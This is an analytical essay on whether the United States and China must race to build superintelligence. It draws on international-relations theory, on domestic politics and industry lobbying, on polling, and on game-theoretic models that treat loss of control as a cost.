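Some gestures should change beliefs much more than others, as made-up numbers can illustrate. Suppose American officials think it equally likely that China's leaders would honour an agreement or exploit it. If leaders who would honour it would make a conciliatory speech 90% of the time, and leaders who would exploit it 60% of the time, hearing the speech should lower the officials' estimate of exploitation from 50% to 40%. If China instead admits inspectors to its largest data centres, which the first group would also do 90% of the time but the second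 only 10%, the estimate should fall from 50% to 10%. Wendt's process can work, but slowly through talk and much faster through acts that leaders who meant to cheat would usually avoid.

Even costly acts reveal only what a government intends today. Copeland (2000), in *The Constructivist Challenge to Structural Realism*, criticised Wendt for neglecting how uncertainty affects states. Offensive realists such as Mearsheimer raise the worry about future leaders against defensive realists, but it also applies to Wendt's friendly states. If a friendly state had a 3% chance of turning hostile each year, it would have about a 46% chance of doing so within twenty years.

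Wendt gave part of an answer in 1995, when he wrote that he could not be certain of walking safely to class but still went, because the possibility of an attack does not make one likely. Americans also cannot know who will govern Britain in twenty years, yet they do not arm against it. Uncertainty about the future is therefore not enough to produce a race. A realist would say that Britain, unlike China, is too weak to worry about. That is a good reply, but it depends on China's power as well as on uncertainty.

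Copeland's objection is strongest if a lead in AI could become permanent, since a country whose partner turned hostile might then never catch up.

Wendt (2004), in *Social Theory as Cartesian Science*, listed a second objection from Copeland, that ideas matter only when states have deeply internalised them, so power and interest explain most of world politics. A state may respect a rule because a stronger state forces it to, because doing so pays, or because its leaders believe the rule is right. Realists can explain the first two without much help from constructivists. Any restraint that the United States and China agreed on in the next few years would probably rest on fear and advantage rather than on a shared sense of right. But each government's view of its own advantage depends on what it believes about the other and about AI, and those beliefs may be wrong.

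### Why "constructed" does not mean "optional"

Wendt argued in 1992 that a competitive system may resist change even though people made it, and he gave two reasons. First, such a system rewards competition and punishes generosity, so a state that behaves differently may suffer before any other follows its example. Second, leaders have commitments to voters and allies that depend on the old picture of the world, and evidence against that picture can itself feel like a threat. Wendt never claimed that states could end a rivalry by deciding to think differently, though people sometimes read constructivism that way.

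Wendt even said that a realist could accept his whole account of how enmity arises and still hold that enmity is almost impossible to undo once established. In his 1995 reply, he said that the important question was how much "slack" a social structure contains. If there is none, officials would be irresponsible to pursue a transformation that must fail, but if there is some, they would be irresponsible to keep a destructive order going. This concedes a good deal to the structural realists, because constructivism then does not establish whether the United States and China could stop racing, only that anarchy alone does not determine the answer.

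The history of the American AI companies shows that people who spread such a belief cannot always reverse it, particularly after others have built budgets, laws and careers on it. Altman and Amodei both helped to persuade Washington that the United States had to stay ahead of China. When they supported a slowdown in September 2026, Trump and Johnson answered with an argument that Altman and Amodei had helped to popularise.

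Beliefs about the race also differ in what would change them. American officials may believe that China's leaders are hostile, that China is racing to superintelligence, and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. Wendt's theory best describes the first belief, since each side's behaviour helps to make the other hostile. The second is a matter of fact, and better intelligence or inspections could correct it if it is wrong. Whether the third is true depends mostly on the technology, so the two governments could become friendly without learning more about it, although they would then have less reason to fear the other's dominance.

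Wendt's main example of a leader who changed a hostile relationship is Mikhail Gorbachev. In the late 1980s Gorbachev realized that Soviet behaviour had helped sustain the Cold War, and he set out to reassure the West. Wendt agreed with Mearsheimer that nuclear weapons gave Gorbachev a margin of safety, but pointed out that another leader might have responded to Soviet decline with aggression. This is good evidence that individual leaders can change a rivalry that looked permanent. Nuclear weapons give China and the United States the same margin of safety today.

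But the Soviet Union broke up within a few years of Gorbachev's reforms, and Chinese leaders have studied why. Xi Jinping reportedly told party officials in 2012 that wavering ideals and convictions in the Soviet party were one important reason. Historians may doubt that reassuring the West caused the collapse, since Gorbachev was changing the economy and the political system at the same time. Still, the prospects of a similar change in Beijing depend more on what Xi believes caused the collapse than on its actual cause.

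## Officials, companies and publics inside the rival states

Xi Jinping's view of the Soviet collapse matters because pressure from abroad does not settle Chinese policy by itself. Someone in each government has to notice the pressure, decide what it requires, and find the money and support to respond. Many scholars of foreign policy therefore think the international system affects what a government does only through domestic politics. If they are right, American voters and AI companies cannot remove China as a rival, but they can change how their government responds to it.

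### From power to policy

*Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy* (Rose 1998) gave the name "neoclassical realism" to a school that combines the two. Neoclassical realists agree with Waltz that a country's relative power limits what its foreign policy can achieve, but they deny that a perfect "transmission belt" connects power to policy. Leaders respond to the balance of power as they see it, which may differ from the actual balance. Some governments also find it much harder than others to tax, conscript or give orders, so they can use less of their country's resources. Rose compares pressure from abroad to a menu because it limits a government's options but is often too vague to determine the details of its policy.

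One of the books he reviewed, Fareed Zakaria's *From Wealth to Power*, is about why the United States expanded so little abroad after the Civil War, even though it was becoming the richest country in the world. Zakaria argues that the federal government was too weak to turn the nation's wealth into ships and soldiers. Something similar may be true of AI. American companies own most of the country's advanced chips and employ most of its leading researchers, and a president cannot simply take them over. China's leaders can command their companies more easily but have fewer advanced chips.

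Thomas Christensen's *Useful Adversaries* argues that leaders sometimes take a harder line against a rival to win public support for a programme that requires sacrifice at home. Truman wanted Americans to pay for the defence of Europe, and Mao wanted the Chinese to make sacrifices for the Great Leap Forward, so each was more hostile to the other's country than he otherwise would have been. An American president who wants money for data centres, or a Chinese leader who wants money for chip factories, faces the same temptation.

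Neoclassical realism is even harder to refute than Waltz's theory, unless its supporters say in advance which officials' perceptions will matter or which company will be able to block a decision.

### Bargaining abroad and at home

Putnam (1988) argued in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* that domestic politics and international relations each sometimes determine the other. He thought it pointless to debate which one does, and wanted to know when and how each happens. He described a leader who negotiates with another country as playing two games at once, because the leader also has to win approval for the deal at home. Putnam called the set of deals that would win approval a "win-set". Two countries can reach an agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

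Suppose the United States and China negotiate a treaty under which each may inspect the other's largest data centres a fixed number of times a year. The president needs two thirds of the Senate to approve it. Enough senators will vote for the treaty if it allows at least 10 inspections, because they think that fewer inspections would miss cheating. Xi's colleagues will accept 15 at most. Any number from 10 to 15 would be acceptable to both sides.

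If an election campaign then convinces voters that China always cheats, senators may raise their minimum to 20. No number would then satisfy both sides, and the treaty would fail even if both leaders wanted it. If a serious AI accident frightens voters instead, senators may settle for 5. Agreement becomes easier, but the president's bargaining position weakens, because Chinese negotiators know the Senate would approve a treaty with only 5 inspections. Something like the first case happened in 1963, when the United States asked for seven inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests and the Soviet Union offered three. Kennedy doubted that the Senate would accept fewer than seven, and the two governments settled for a partial ban.

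*Diplomacy and domestic politics* makes clear that the approval can be formal or informal, so the theory also applies to China. Xi does not need a parliament's consent in any meaningful sense, but he would struggle to carry out a treaty that the army and the security services opposed.

Foreign pressure can also strengthen one side of a domestic argument. Putnam's opening example was the 1978 summit in Bonn, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. In each country, some officials already wanted the policy but could not get it adopted until foreigners asked for it. A rival's policy can also weaken domestic advocates of caution. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the White House had published an AI Action Plan that opened by declaring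 a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant complained that the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

The same thing happens in Washington. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared beside two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international cooperation on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Attacks like this shrink the American win-set, the range of agreements that could win domestic approval, before negotiations begin by making it politically risky to explore a deal.

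### Who profits from an exaggerated threat

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), Jack Snyder asked why great powers so often expand until they provoke a coalition that defeats them. Structural realists would expect a state to stop sooner. Snyder blamed groups that profit from expansion, arms or protection. Each group gains a great deal from its programme, while the cost is spread over all taxpayers, most of whom barely notice it. The groups also know more than the public about the threat they describe. When several of them trade support, a government may adopt all their programmes and end up with more enemies than any one group intended.

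His best example is Germany before 1914. Industrialists and the navy wanted a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain, and landowners wanted grain tariffs, which angered Russia. The groups supported each other's demands. To justify both policies, they and their allies told the public that hostile powers were encircling Germany, a claim that became truer as the policies went ahead.

Snyder expected this to be worst where a few groups share power and ordinary voters have little say. Democracies should do better, because voters harmed by a mistaken policy can remove the government. But voters can correct a mistake only if they know about it, and a handful of AI companies hold most of the information about what their systems can do. Rendall and colleagues cite Snyder when they compare the technology industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which well-informed groups exaggerated foreign threats. They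 acknowledge that some of the lobbyists probably believe what they say.

### The technology companies as power brokers

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues tested this suspicion in *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a preprint on technology companies as "power brokers". They traced how people in the industry used the idea of a race with China and which policies they asked for when they used it. A co-author summarised much of the work for Transformer.

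American technology companies have used competition with China to support a wide range of requests. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. Scale AI and Palantir, which sell AI systems to the armed forces, cited China when arguing for more military spending on AI. The Pentagon's annual request for AI rose from roughly $800 million to $1.8 billion between 2021 and 2024. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch.

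When the White House asked for comments on its Action Plan in early 2025, OpenAI's reply mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds similar language in the replies from Anthropic and Google. Google's reply also said that "policy decisions will determine the outcome", which suggests that the companies that talk most about the race do not believe rivalry between states has already determined how it will end.

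The companies also drew opposite conclusions from the same rivalry. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on selling chips to China to keep it from building powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the controls misguided and said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each company's idea of how to beat China fits its own business or beliefs about AI, so the rivalry alone cannot have produced both. The dispute also differs from Snyder's account of Germany, where the groups traded favours, because Anthropic and Nvidia wanted incompatible things and officials had to choose between them.

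Tracing arguments in this way can show that companies made the argument and that governments then adopted some of the policies, but it cannot show that officials would have decided otherwise without the companies. Some of Biden's advisers had worried about advanced AI for years before they entered government. The charge of self-interest also applies to more people than the industry's critics sometimes admit. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded research centres whose staff helped design the chip controls, is Transformer's main funder, according to the article's disclosure.

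He and Heeks reviewed the wider literature on an "AI cold war". They found that governments and policy experts drive the story largely by framing AI as a security issue, while critics say the story exaggerates China's abilities and serves technology firms and defence contractors.

Companies, investors, universities and civil society groups all responded to the Action Plan consultation. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka compared what these groups asked for and found that they disagreed in recognisable patterns. The plan the White House published called for removing regulatory barriers, speeding up data centre construction and discouraging state AI laws. Several of the officials responsible for AI had worked for or invested in the companies that wanted these measures.

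### What Americans want and how much they care

Most Americans are wary of AI. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half said they were more concerned than excited, 10% said they were more excited than concerned, and most of the rest felt both equally. In August 2025, Reuters/Ipsos polled 4,446 adults, and 71% said they were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently.

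In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against unsafe AI, polled about 2,000 American adults on superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop it until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. That figure includes people who thought nobody should ever develop it. The institute had an interest in a high number because it was collecting signatures for a ban at about the same time, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

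Roussel and colleagues argue that the public's sense of danger is growing, but their polling evidence is thin. In 2023 a YouGov poll found 43% of respondents at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and about 60% supported a six-month pause in AI development. The 2023 questions differed from those in the 2025 poll, so the results cannot establish a trend. Most Americans may simply have favoured caution ever since pollsters began to ask.

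A person who wants proof of safety before anyone builds superintelligence could still oppose an American pause that left China free to continue. Politicians who reject a slowdown are considering what China would do, which the headline poll figure does not measure. Pollsters would learn more by asking the same people about a pause that China joined and about one that it did not.

People also don't always vote on their opinions about AI. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and in 2025 they mostly named the government, immigration and the economy, while few named AI. A senator can safely go against a 64% majority if hardly anyone in it will change their vote over the issue, but a company that expects to lose billions from a law will spend heavily to stop it. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI helped launch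 Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry. Meta launched two funds of its own.

The November 2026 midterm elections are a poor measure of what the public wants from AI policy, because few people choose a member of Congress over AI. Voters may come to care about AI through their electricity bills. In November 2025, Democrats won by wide margins two seats on the commission that regulates electricity prices in Georgia, after a campaign about rising bills in which new data centres were one of the complaints. A movement against data centres could slow AI development even if most of its members never thought about superintelligence.

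### What the nuclear freeze campaign achieved

The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s is the best-studied case of a public trying to change arms policy during a rivalry between great powers. In 1980 the arms researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 as many as a million people gathered in New York to support disarmament. That year voters in nine of the ten states that held referendums on a freeze approved it, and in May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a resolution in favour.

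The Senate did not pass the nuclear freeze resolution, and neither superpower froze its arsenal. In 1984 Ronald Reagan, the freeze's leading opponent, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. Millions of Americans evidently voted for Reagan even though they agreed with the freeze campaign.

Jeffrey Knopf nevertheless concluded in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that the campaign had changed policy. He used statistics and case histories to study American decisions about strategic arms talks from Eisenhower to Reagan, and found that citizen activism had repeatedly pushed governments towards negotiation. Protest could make a president worry about re-election, help members of Congress form a coalition, or give arguments to officials who already wanted talks.

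Reagan's government had been in no hurry to resume talks on long-range weapons. Reagan proposed them in May 1982, as the campaign was growing, and they opened in June. Members of Congress later used their votes on a new missile, the MX, to demand a more flexible negotiating position.

There are other explanations. Reagan hated nuclear weapons and had always said that he would negotiate once the United States had rearmed. Reports in 1983 that Soviet leaders feared an American attack also shook him. Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, was willing to make concessions that earlier Soviet leaders had refused.

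The dates help to separate these explanations. Gorbachev's leadership cannot explain why talks opened in 1982, but it explains the treaties of 1987 and 1991 much better than the freeze campaign does, since the campaign had faded by then. Reagan's plan to rearm first is harder to rule out, because it would also have led to talks, only later. Most likely, the campaign brought the talks forward and made them harder to abandon, while their results depended mainly on who governed in Moscow.

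The nuclear freeze campaign demanded that both superpowers stop, which answered the objection that the Soviet Union would gain from American restraint. People who want slower AI development could make the same kind of demand, but they would have more trouble explaining what they want to stop, because a missile is easier to define than a dangerous advance in AI.

### State laws, Washington and the companies' employees

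US states have led on AI regulation, while the federal government has taken what *Techno-Federalism* (Wu 2025) calls a backseat role. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website funded by Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has restricted particular uses of AI, and in August 2025 it barred AI systems from providing therapy.

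The industry and its allies in Washington have tried to override such laws. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, and supporters argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

The Senate vote suggests that fear of China does not decide American AI policy. Governors of both parties had objected to losing their powers, and some senators wanted to protect children or musicians from AI. The Senate almost unanimously put these ordinary domestic concerns ahead of an argument about national security. But the laws that survived mostly require companies to publish and report information, and none limits how fast a company may develop AI. The vote is therefore much weaker evidence about the pace of the race than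 about domestic safety rules.

Employees may have more influence over a company than voters do, because AI researchers are scarce and can leave for a competitor. In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Two months later Amodei published his first essay on slowing down under almost the same title. He may have been responding to his own staff, or to the same incidents that had worried them.

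On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies, which included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, accepted internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on the subject, the Associated Press and Forbes reported. Two weeks earlier Trump had dismissed calls for a slowdown. China had not become weaker or friendlier in those two weeks, so the reasons for the accord were probably domestic. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so even a president who thought speed was vital could sign it without slowing down.

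### Officials and the public in China

Chinese AI policy also comes from people who want different things. The national AI+ Initiative, which sets out how industries should adopt AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. In its five-year plan released in March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The country's main planning agency compares AI to electricity and the steam engine. The government has not pooled the nation's computing power in a single project, which a state effort to build AGI would probably require.

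The heads of some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and Roussel and colleagues mention a plan by Alibaba's chief executive for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. American writers who quote these executives as proof of China's aims are treating a company as if it were the state, and they would rightly object if a Chinese analyst quoted Altman as proof of American aims.

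Authority is more centralised in China than in the United States, but Wu finds that Chinese local governments have been pivotal in carrying out AI policies and experimenting with them. A city that competes for AI companies has its own reasons to spend money on data centres, and foreigners may mistake the result for a national plan. Snyder's theory should apply in China too, because Chinese chip makers and weapons designers gain from a frightening picture of the United States, but they do most of their lobbying where outsiders cannot see it.

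The Chinese public seems much more positive about AI than the American public. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos surveys people online, so its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, and some people may be careful about what they tell pollsters. Even so, there is little sign of public pressure on Chinese leaders to slow AI development.

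Public opinion can affect a government that does not face elections. China dropped most of its Covid restrictions within weeks of the protests of November 2022, although the virus was already spreading out of control and the economy was suffering. Nationalist feeling can limit what leaders can concede. Jessica Chen Weiss argued in *Powerful Patriots* (2014) that Chinese leaders sometimes allow anti-foreign protests to show that they cannot back down, as they did after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and prevent such protests when they want a settlement. If she is right, China's win-set may look small partly because its leaders have chosen to make it look small.

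### Whether domestic politics matters when the stakes are high

A realist can accept nearly all of this and reply that domestic groups win mainly when little security is at stake. States may ban AI therapists and require safety reports because neither affects the balance of power much. The freeze campaign got talks, which required the United States to give up almost nothing, but it did not get a freeze. In September 2026, companies accepted auditors but did not accept any limit on how fast they develop AI.

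Realists can also cite Rose's argument that theories that explain foreign policy purely by domestic politics cannot easily explain why very different governments act alike in similar positions. Biden and Trump had different parties, donors and advisers. Yet reporters who interviewed Biden's senior officials wrote that every conversation came back to China, and Trump's Action Plan aimed at "global dominance". The rivalry continued despite a complete change of personnel, so it probably has causes outside the White House.

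But the two presidents pursued the rivalry differently. Biden's government tried to keep advanced chips from China, partly because some officials thought that AGI might be near and that the first country to build it would dominate. Trump's government later loosened the controls. Sriram Krishnan, one of his AI advisers, had called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". This fits Rose's menu well, since both presidents wanted the United States to stay ahead and their advisers' beliefs about the technology helped determine what they thought that required.

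Public opposition also helped change US nuclear weapons policy on a serious matter of security. In 1968 and 1969, people near Boston, Chicago and Seattle protested against plans to put nuclear-armed missile interceptors close to their homes. Nixon moved the planned sites away from the cities, and the Senate approved the reduced system only because the vice-president broke a tie. Realists can answer that the interceptors would not have worked well, so the country lost little by giving up the larger plan. But many officers and officials thought otherwise at the time. If realists judge how high the stakes were only after they know who won, no outcome could prove their reply wrong.

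To test the claim that high stakes override domestic politics, realists would need to measure the stakes beforehand, but the officials who assess them in AI get much of their information from the companies. Researchers could examine this influence once governments release the records. If intelligence agencies already considered Chinese AI a grave threat before the companies began to lobby, the companies probably changed the details of American policy more than its direction. If the agencies' warnings mostly repeated what executives had told them, the high stakes were partly a product of domestic politics.

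## Whether racing is each state's best choice

Even if the stakes are as high as the most alarmed officials believe, and each government ignores its lobbyists and voters and does whatever is best for the country, racing may not be its best choice, though many people assume it would be. The best choice can depend on how good or bad each outcome would be for each side, even when nobody can enforce a promise. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to check the assumption because it requires people to state those values.

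### Two games under the same anarchy

People who say that a mutual slowdown in AI is impossible usually have in mind the prisoner's dilemma, a game invented in 1950 by Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both betray. In the AI version, racing takes the place of betrayal.

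The stag hunt, or trust dilemma, comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if all of them stay at their posts, but any hunter can leave and catch a hare alone. A share of the stag is better than a hare, so each hunter should stay if he expects the others to stay, and go after the hare if he expects someone to leave. Waltz used this story in 1959 to show how anarchy leads to conflict, but in this game anarchy leads to conflict only if the hunters distrust each other.

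*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a model that can produce either game. Two equally capable countries choose between careful and accelerated development of AGI. One of them is sure to develop it first, and a country improves its chances of being first by accelerating. If either country accelerates, the added danger of accidents, misuse and war lowers the payoff for both.

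Some made-up values show how the model works. Coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 4. Countries that make the same choice each have a 50% chance of coming first, but a careful country has only a 25% chance against one that races. If the shared cost is 1, the payoffs are as follows, with the American payoff first:

| | China is careful | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States is careful** | 7, 7 | 4.5, 7.5 |
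| **The United States races** | 7.5, 4.5 | 6, 6 |

The United States gains by racing whatever China does, and so does China. They end up with 6 each when they could have had 7, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If the shared cost is 2, the payoffs change:

| | China is careful | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States is careful** | 7, 7 | 3.5, 6.5 |
| **The United States races** | 6.5, 3.5 | 5, 5 |

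The United States should still race if China does, but it now does better by being careful if China is careful, which makes this a stag hunt. Only the danger has changed. The two countries are as strong as before, and there is still no authority above them.

In this model, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the extra chance of winning from racing, times the difference in value between first and second prize, exceeds the shared cost. Here the product is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. If followers could copy the leader so easily that coming second was worth as much as coming first, a country would gain nothing by racing.

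A government that sees little danger in AI may be in a different game, called deadlock, in which each side prefers both racing to both holding back. It would refuse a slowdown even if it trusted its rival completely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses such payoffs for a single round: two unsafe players get 2 each, and two careful players get 1 each. But unsafe players also build up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole game, two players who are always careful expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. Once the risk is above about 13%, both would be better off if both were careful.

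### Enmity and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave the first formal account of how competition could lead AI developers to neglect safety. In its model, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus s builds the first powerful AI, which is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

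If nobody knows how capable any team is, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), where e is the enmity between teams, or full safety if that number is above 1. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 1, both choose 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Halving the enmity in the two-team case removes the risk.

Surprisingly, information makes disaster more likely in the model. If two teams with maximum enmity know how capable they both are, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. A leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead, and it would have been more careful if it had not known. Openness might therefore fail to calm a race, because inspectors who reported each side's progress might give both a reason to hurry.

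These results depend on the value the model assigns to disaster. At maximum enmity, a team values a rival's safe success at 0, the same as a disaster, so a team that expects to lose the race is no worse off for risking disaster. Few people who fear losing control of superintelligence would agree that a disaster is no worse than coming second.

### How the danger changes the game

Roussel and colleagues model a race in which a disaster can be much worse than defeat. Their paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed, but readers can check its mathematics. Two states each choose to pause or race. If the winner keeps control of its system, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states get −C. A winner that paused always keeps control, while one that raced keeps control with probability s.

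P is a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. The number σ stands for uncertainty about the technology, and the larger it is, the less a lead or extra speed improves a state's chances. Racing gives a boost of B = (1 − s)/σ. It raises the chance of beating a pausing rival from P to R = P/(P + (1 − P)e^−B), while pausing beside a racing rival lowers it to S = P/(P + (1 − P)e^B). A state's expected payoff is

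(chance of winning) × [own safety − (1 − own safety) × C] + (chance of losing) × [rival's safety × (1 − W) − (1 − rival's safety) × C]

If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 1 − W + PW, and racing is worth 1 − W + R[W − (1 − s)(1 + C)]. Comparing the two shows that pausing is best if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^−B) × (1 − P) − 1

If the rival races, call the value of losing to it L. Pausing is then worth L + S[sW + (1 − s)(1 + C)], and racing is worth L + PsW, so pausing is best if

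C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

Suppose two states are equally capable, so P is 0.5, and the winner takes everything, so W is 1. The preprint assumes a 15% chance that a winner who raced loses control, which makes s 0.85. The 15% figure is a judgement made after looking at surveys of researchers, not a measurement. If σ is 0.1, B is 1.5, and a state that races alone has an 82% chance of winning. The two thresholds are about 1.59 and 8.86. The table shows one state's payoffs for three values of C.

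| | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| **Game** | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Pausing is always best |

With W at 1, C determines the highest risk of catastrophe a government would accept for a chance at a safe win instead of certain defeat. That limit is 50% for C = 1, 20% for C = 4, and about 9% for C = 10. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) cite a much more cautious view from the physicist Arthur Compton. When scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, he thought it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than risk ending humanity.

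If the loser keeps more, the thresholds fall. With W at 0.7 they are about 0.81 and 5.91, so a government with C = 1 is in a stag hunt instead of a prisoner's dilemma. Greater uncertainty also favours pausing. With W back at 1 and σ doubled to 0.2, the thresholds are 0.76 and 2.16.

Two stag hunts can differ greatly in how much trust they require. With C = 4 and W = 1, a state should pause if it thinks there is at least a 31% chance that its rival will pause. With C = 1 and W = 0.7, it needs to be about 85% sure. A government in the second position could want a joint pause and still sensibly race because it isn't sure enough that its rival will pause.

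Anarchy and the distribution of power are the same in every column of the table, so someone who knew only Waltz's structure could not say which column the United States and China were in. A realist can reply that C and W are facts about the technology, which governments will eventually have to face. That may be true, but governments have to choose before they know these facts, so their beliefs about the danger can change what they do while the balance of power stays the same. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, though part of their evidence is limited polling.

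The third column is less reliable than the other two, because a pause in the model is a slower and perfectly safe way to compete. A state that pauses while its rival races still wins 18% of the time. If it stopped work completely, it could not win, and it would face the same 15% risk from its rival as if it had raced, so it would do better by racing however high C was. If mutual restraint is still worth 0.5, two states that trust each other should halt once C is above about 2.3, but neither should halt alone. The RAND model has the same feature, since both countries suffer the shared harm if either accelerates. A second careless project would probably add to the danger, which would strengthen the case for stopping alone.

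### Whether racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions people use to justify racing to superintelligence also imply that racing is dangerous. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put their survival first.

Like Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, they expect a rival to consider attacking if it would soon be helpless. Secrecy cannot solve this problem. If the rival's spies succeed, it can keep up by stealing research, and if they fail, it may decide that force is its only chance. The rival might hold back if it expected to win the race, but then the race would be so close that neither side could risk slowing down for safety.

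The same assumptions make loss of control more likely. If capabilities grew slowly, other states could catch up or intervene before anyone gained a decisive advantage. Such an advantage therefore requires very fast growth, which gives engineers the least time to learn how to control each new system. Katzke and Futerman also share Deudney's worry that nobody could check the winner, in which case an American victory might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

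This is a strong reply to people who say that winning would make their country safe, but it does not by itself show that the race is a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which a government should race. It sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if it doesn't. They assume that a state regards being at a rival's mercy as no better than extinction. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, that assumption means C is 0 when W is 1, which makes the game a severe prisoner's dilemma. At parity, racing against a pausing rival is worth about 0.69, compared with 0.50 for mutual restraint.

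For a state with these values, the danger of losing control is therefore not enough to make restraint attractive, but the risk of war could be. If racing while its rival held back brought an expected loss from war of more than about 0.2, a fifth of the value of a safe win, the state would no longer be tempted to race. The case against racing then depends on whether the rival would attack, and it is weaker for people who think the rival would only protest.

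Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also end with a stag hunt. They argue that deterrence and cooperation would limit the dangers, so they raise the value of mutual restraint in their table from 3 to 5, which makes it worth more than racing while the other side holds back. Their argument for the increase is reasonable, but nobody has measured its size. Someone who expected smaller benefits from cooperation could use the same table to recommend racing.

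### When the two governments disagree

Now suppose the two governments estimate the danger differently. They are equally capable and W is 1, but American officials put C at 4 and Chinese officials put it at 1. China should race whatever the United States does. Once American officials realize this, they should race too, because at C = 4 pausing is best only if the rival is likely to pause. The lower estimate of the danger therefore determines what both governments should do.

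American officials who came to fear superintelligence would therefore have to find out whether Chinese officials feared it too, and convince them if they did not. Warnings from a rival are hard to believe, since a state that wanted the other to slow down would exaggerate the danger. Some Chinese experts suspected this motive behind Amodei's appeal in September 2026. An accident that both sides could study for themselves would probably be more persuasive.

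The two countries may also differ in capability. Suppose one is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time if both make the same choice, with the other values as in the worked example. If C is 2, the leader should pause even if the other races, because it will probably win anyway and racing would add risk. The laggard should race, since that raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. It would join a pause only if C were above about 3.6.

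The leader in this example has the freedom that Waltz allowed very strong states, but its lead also makes restraint unattractive to the laggard. If China is the laggard, American officials could lose little by pausing, and China might still not follow. The leader could change this by promising to share the benefits of winning. If a safe loss were worth 0.4 to the laggard instead of 0, the laggard would pause too at C = 2. But it would have to trust the leader to keep that promise after winning, when nobody could enforce it.

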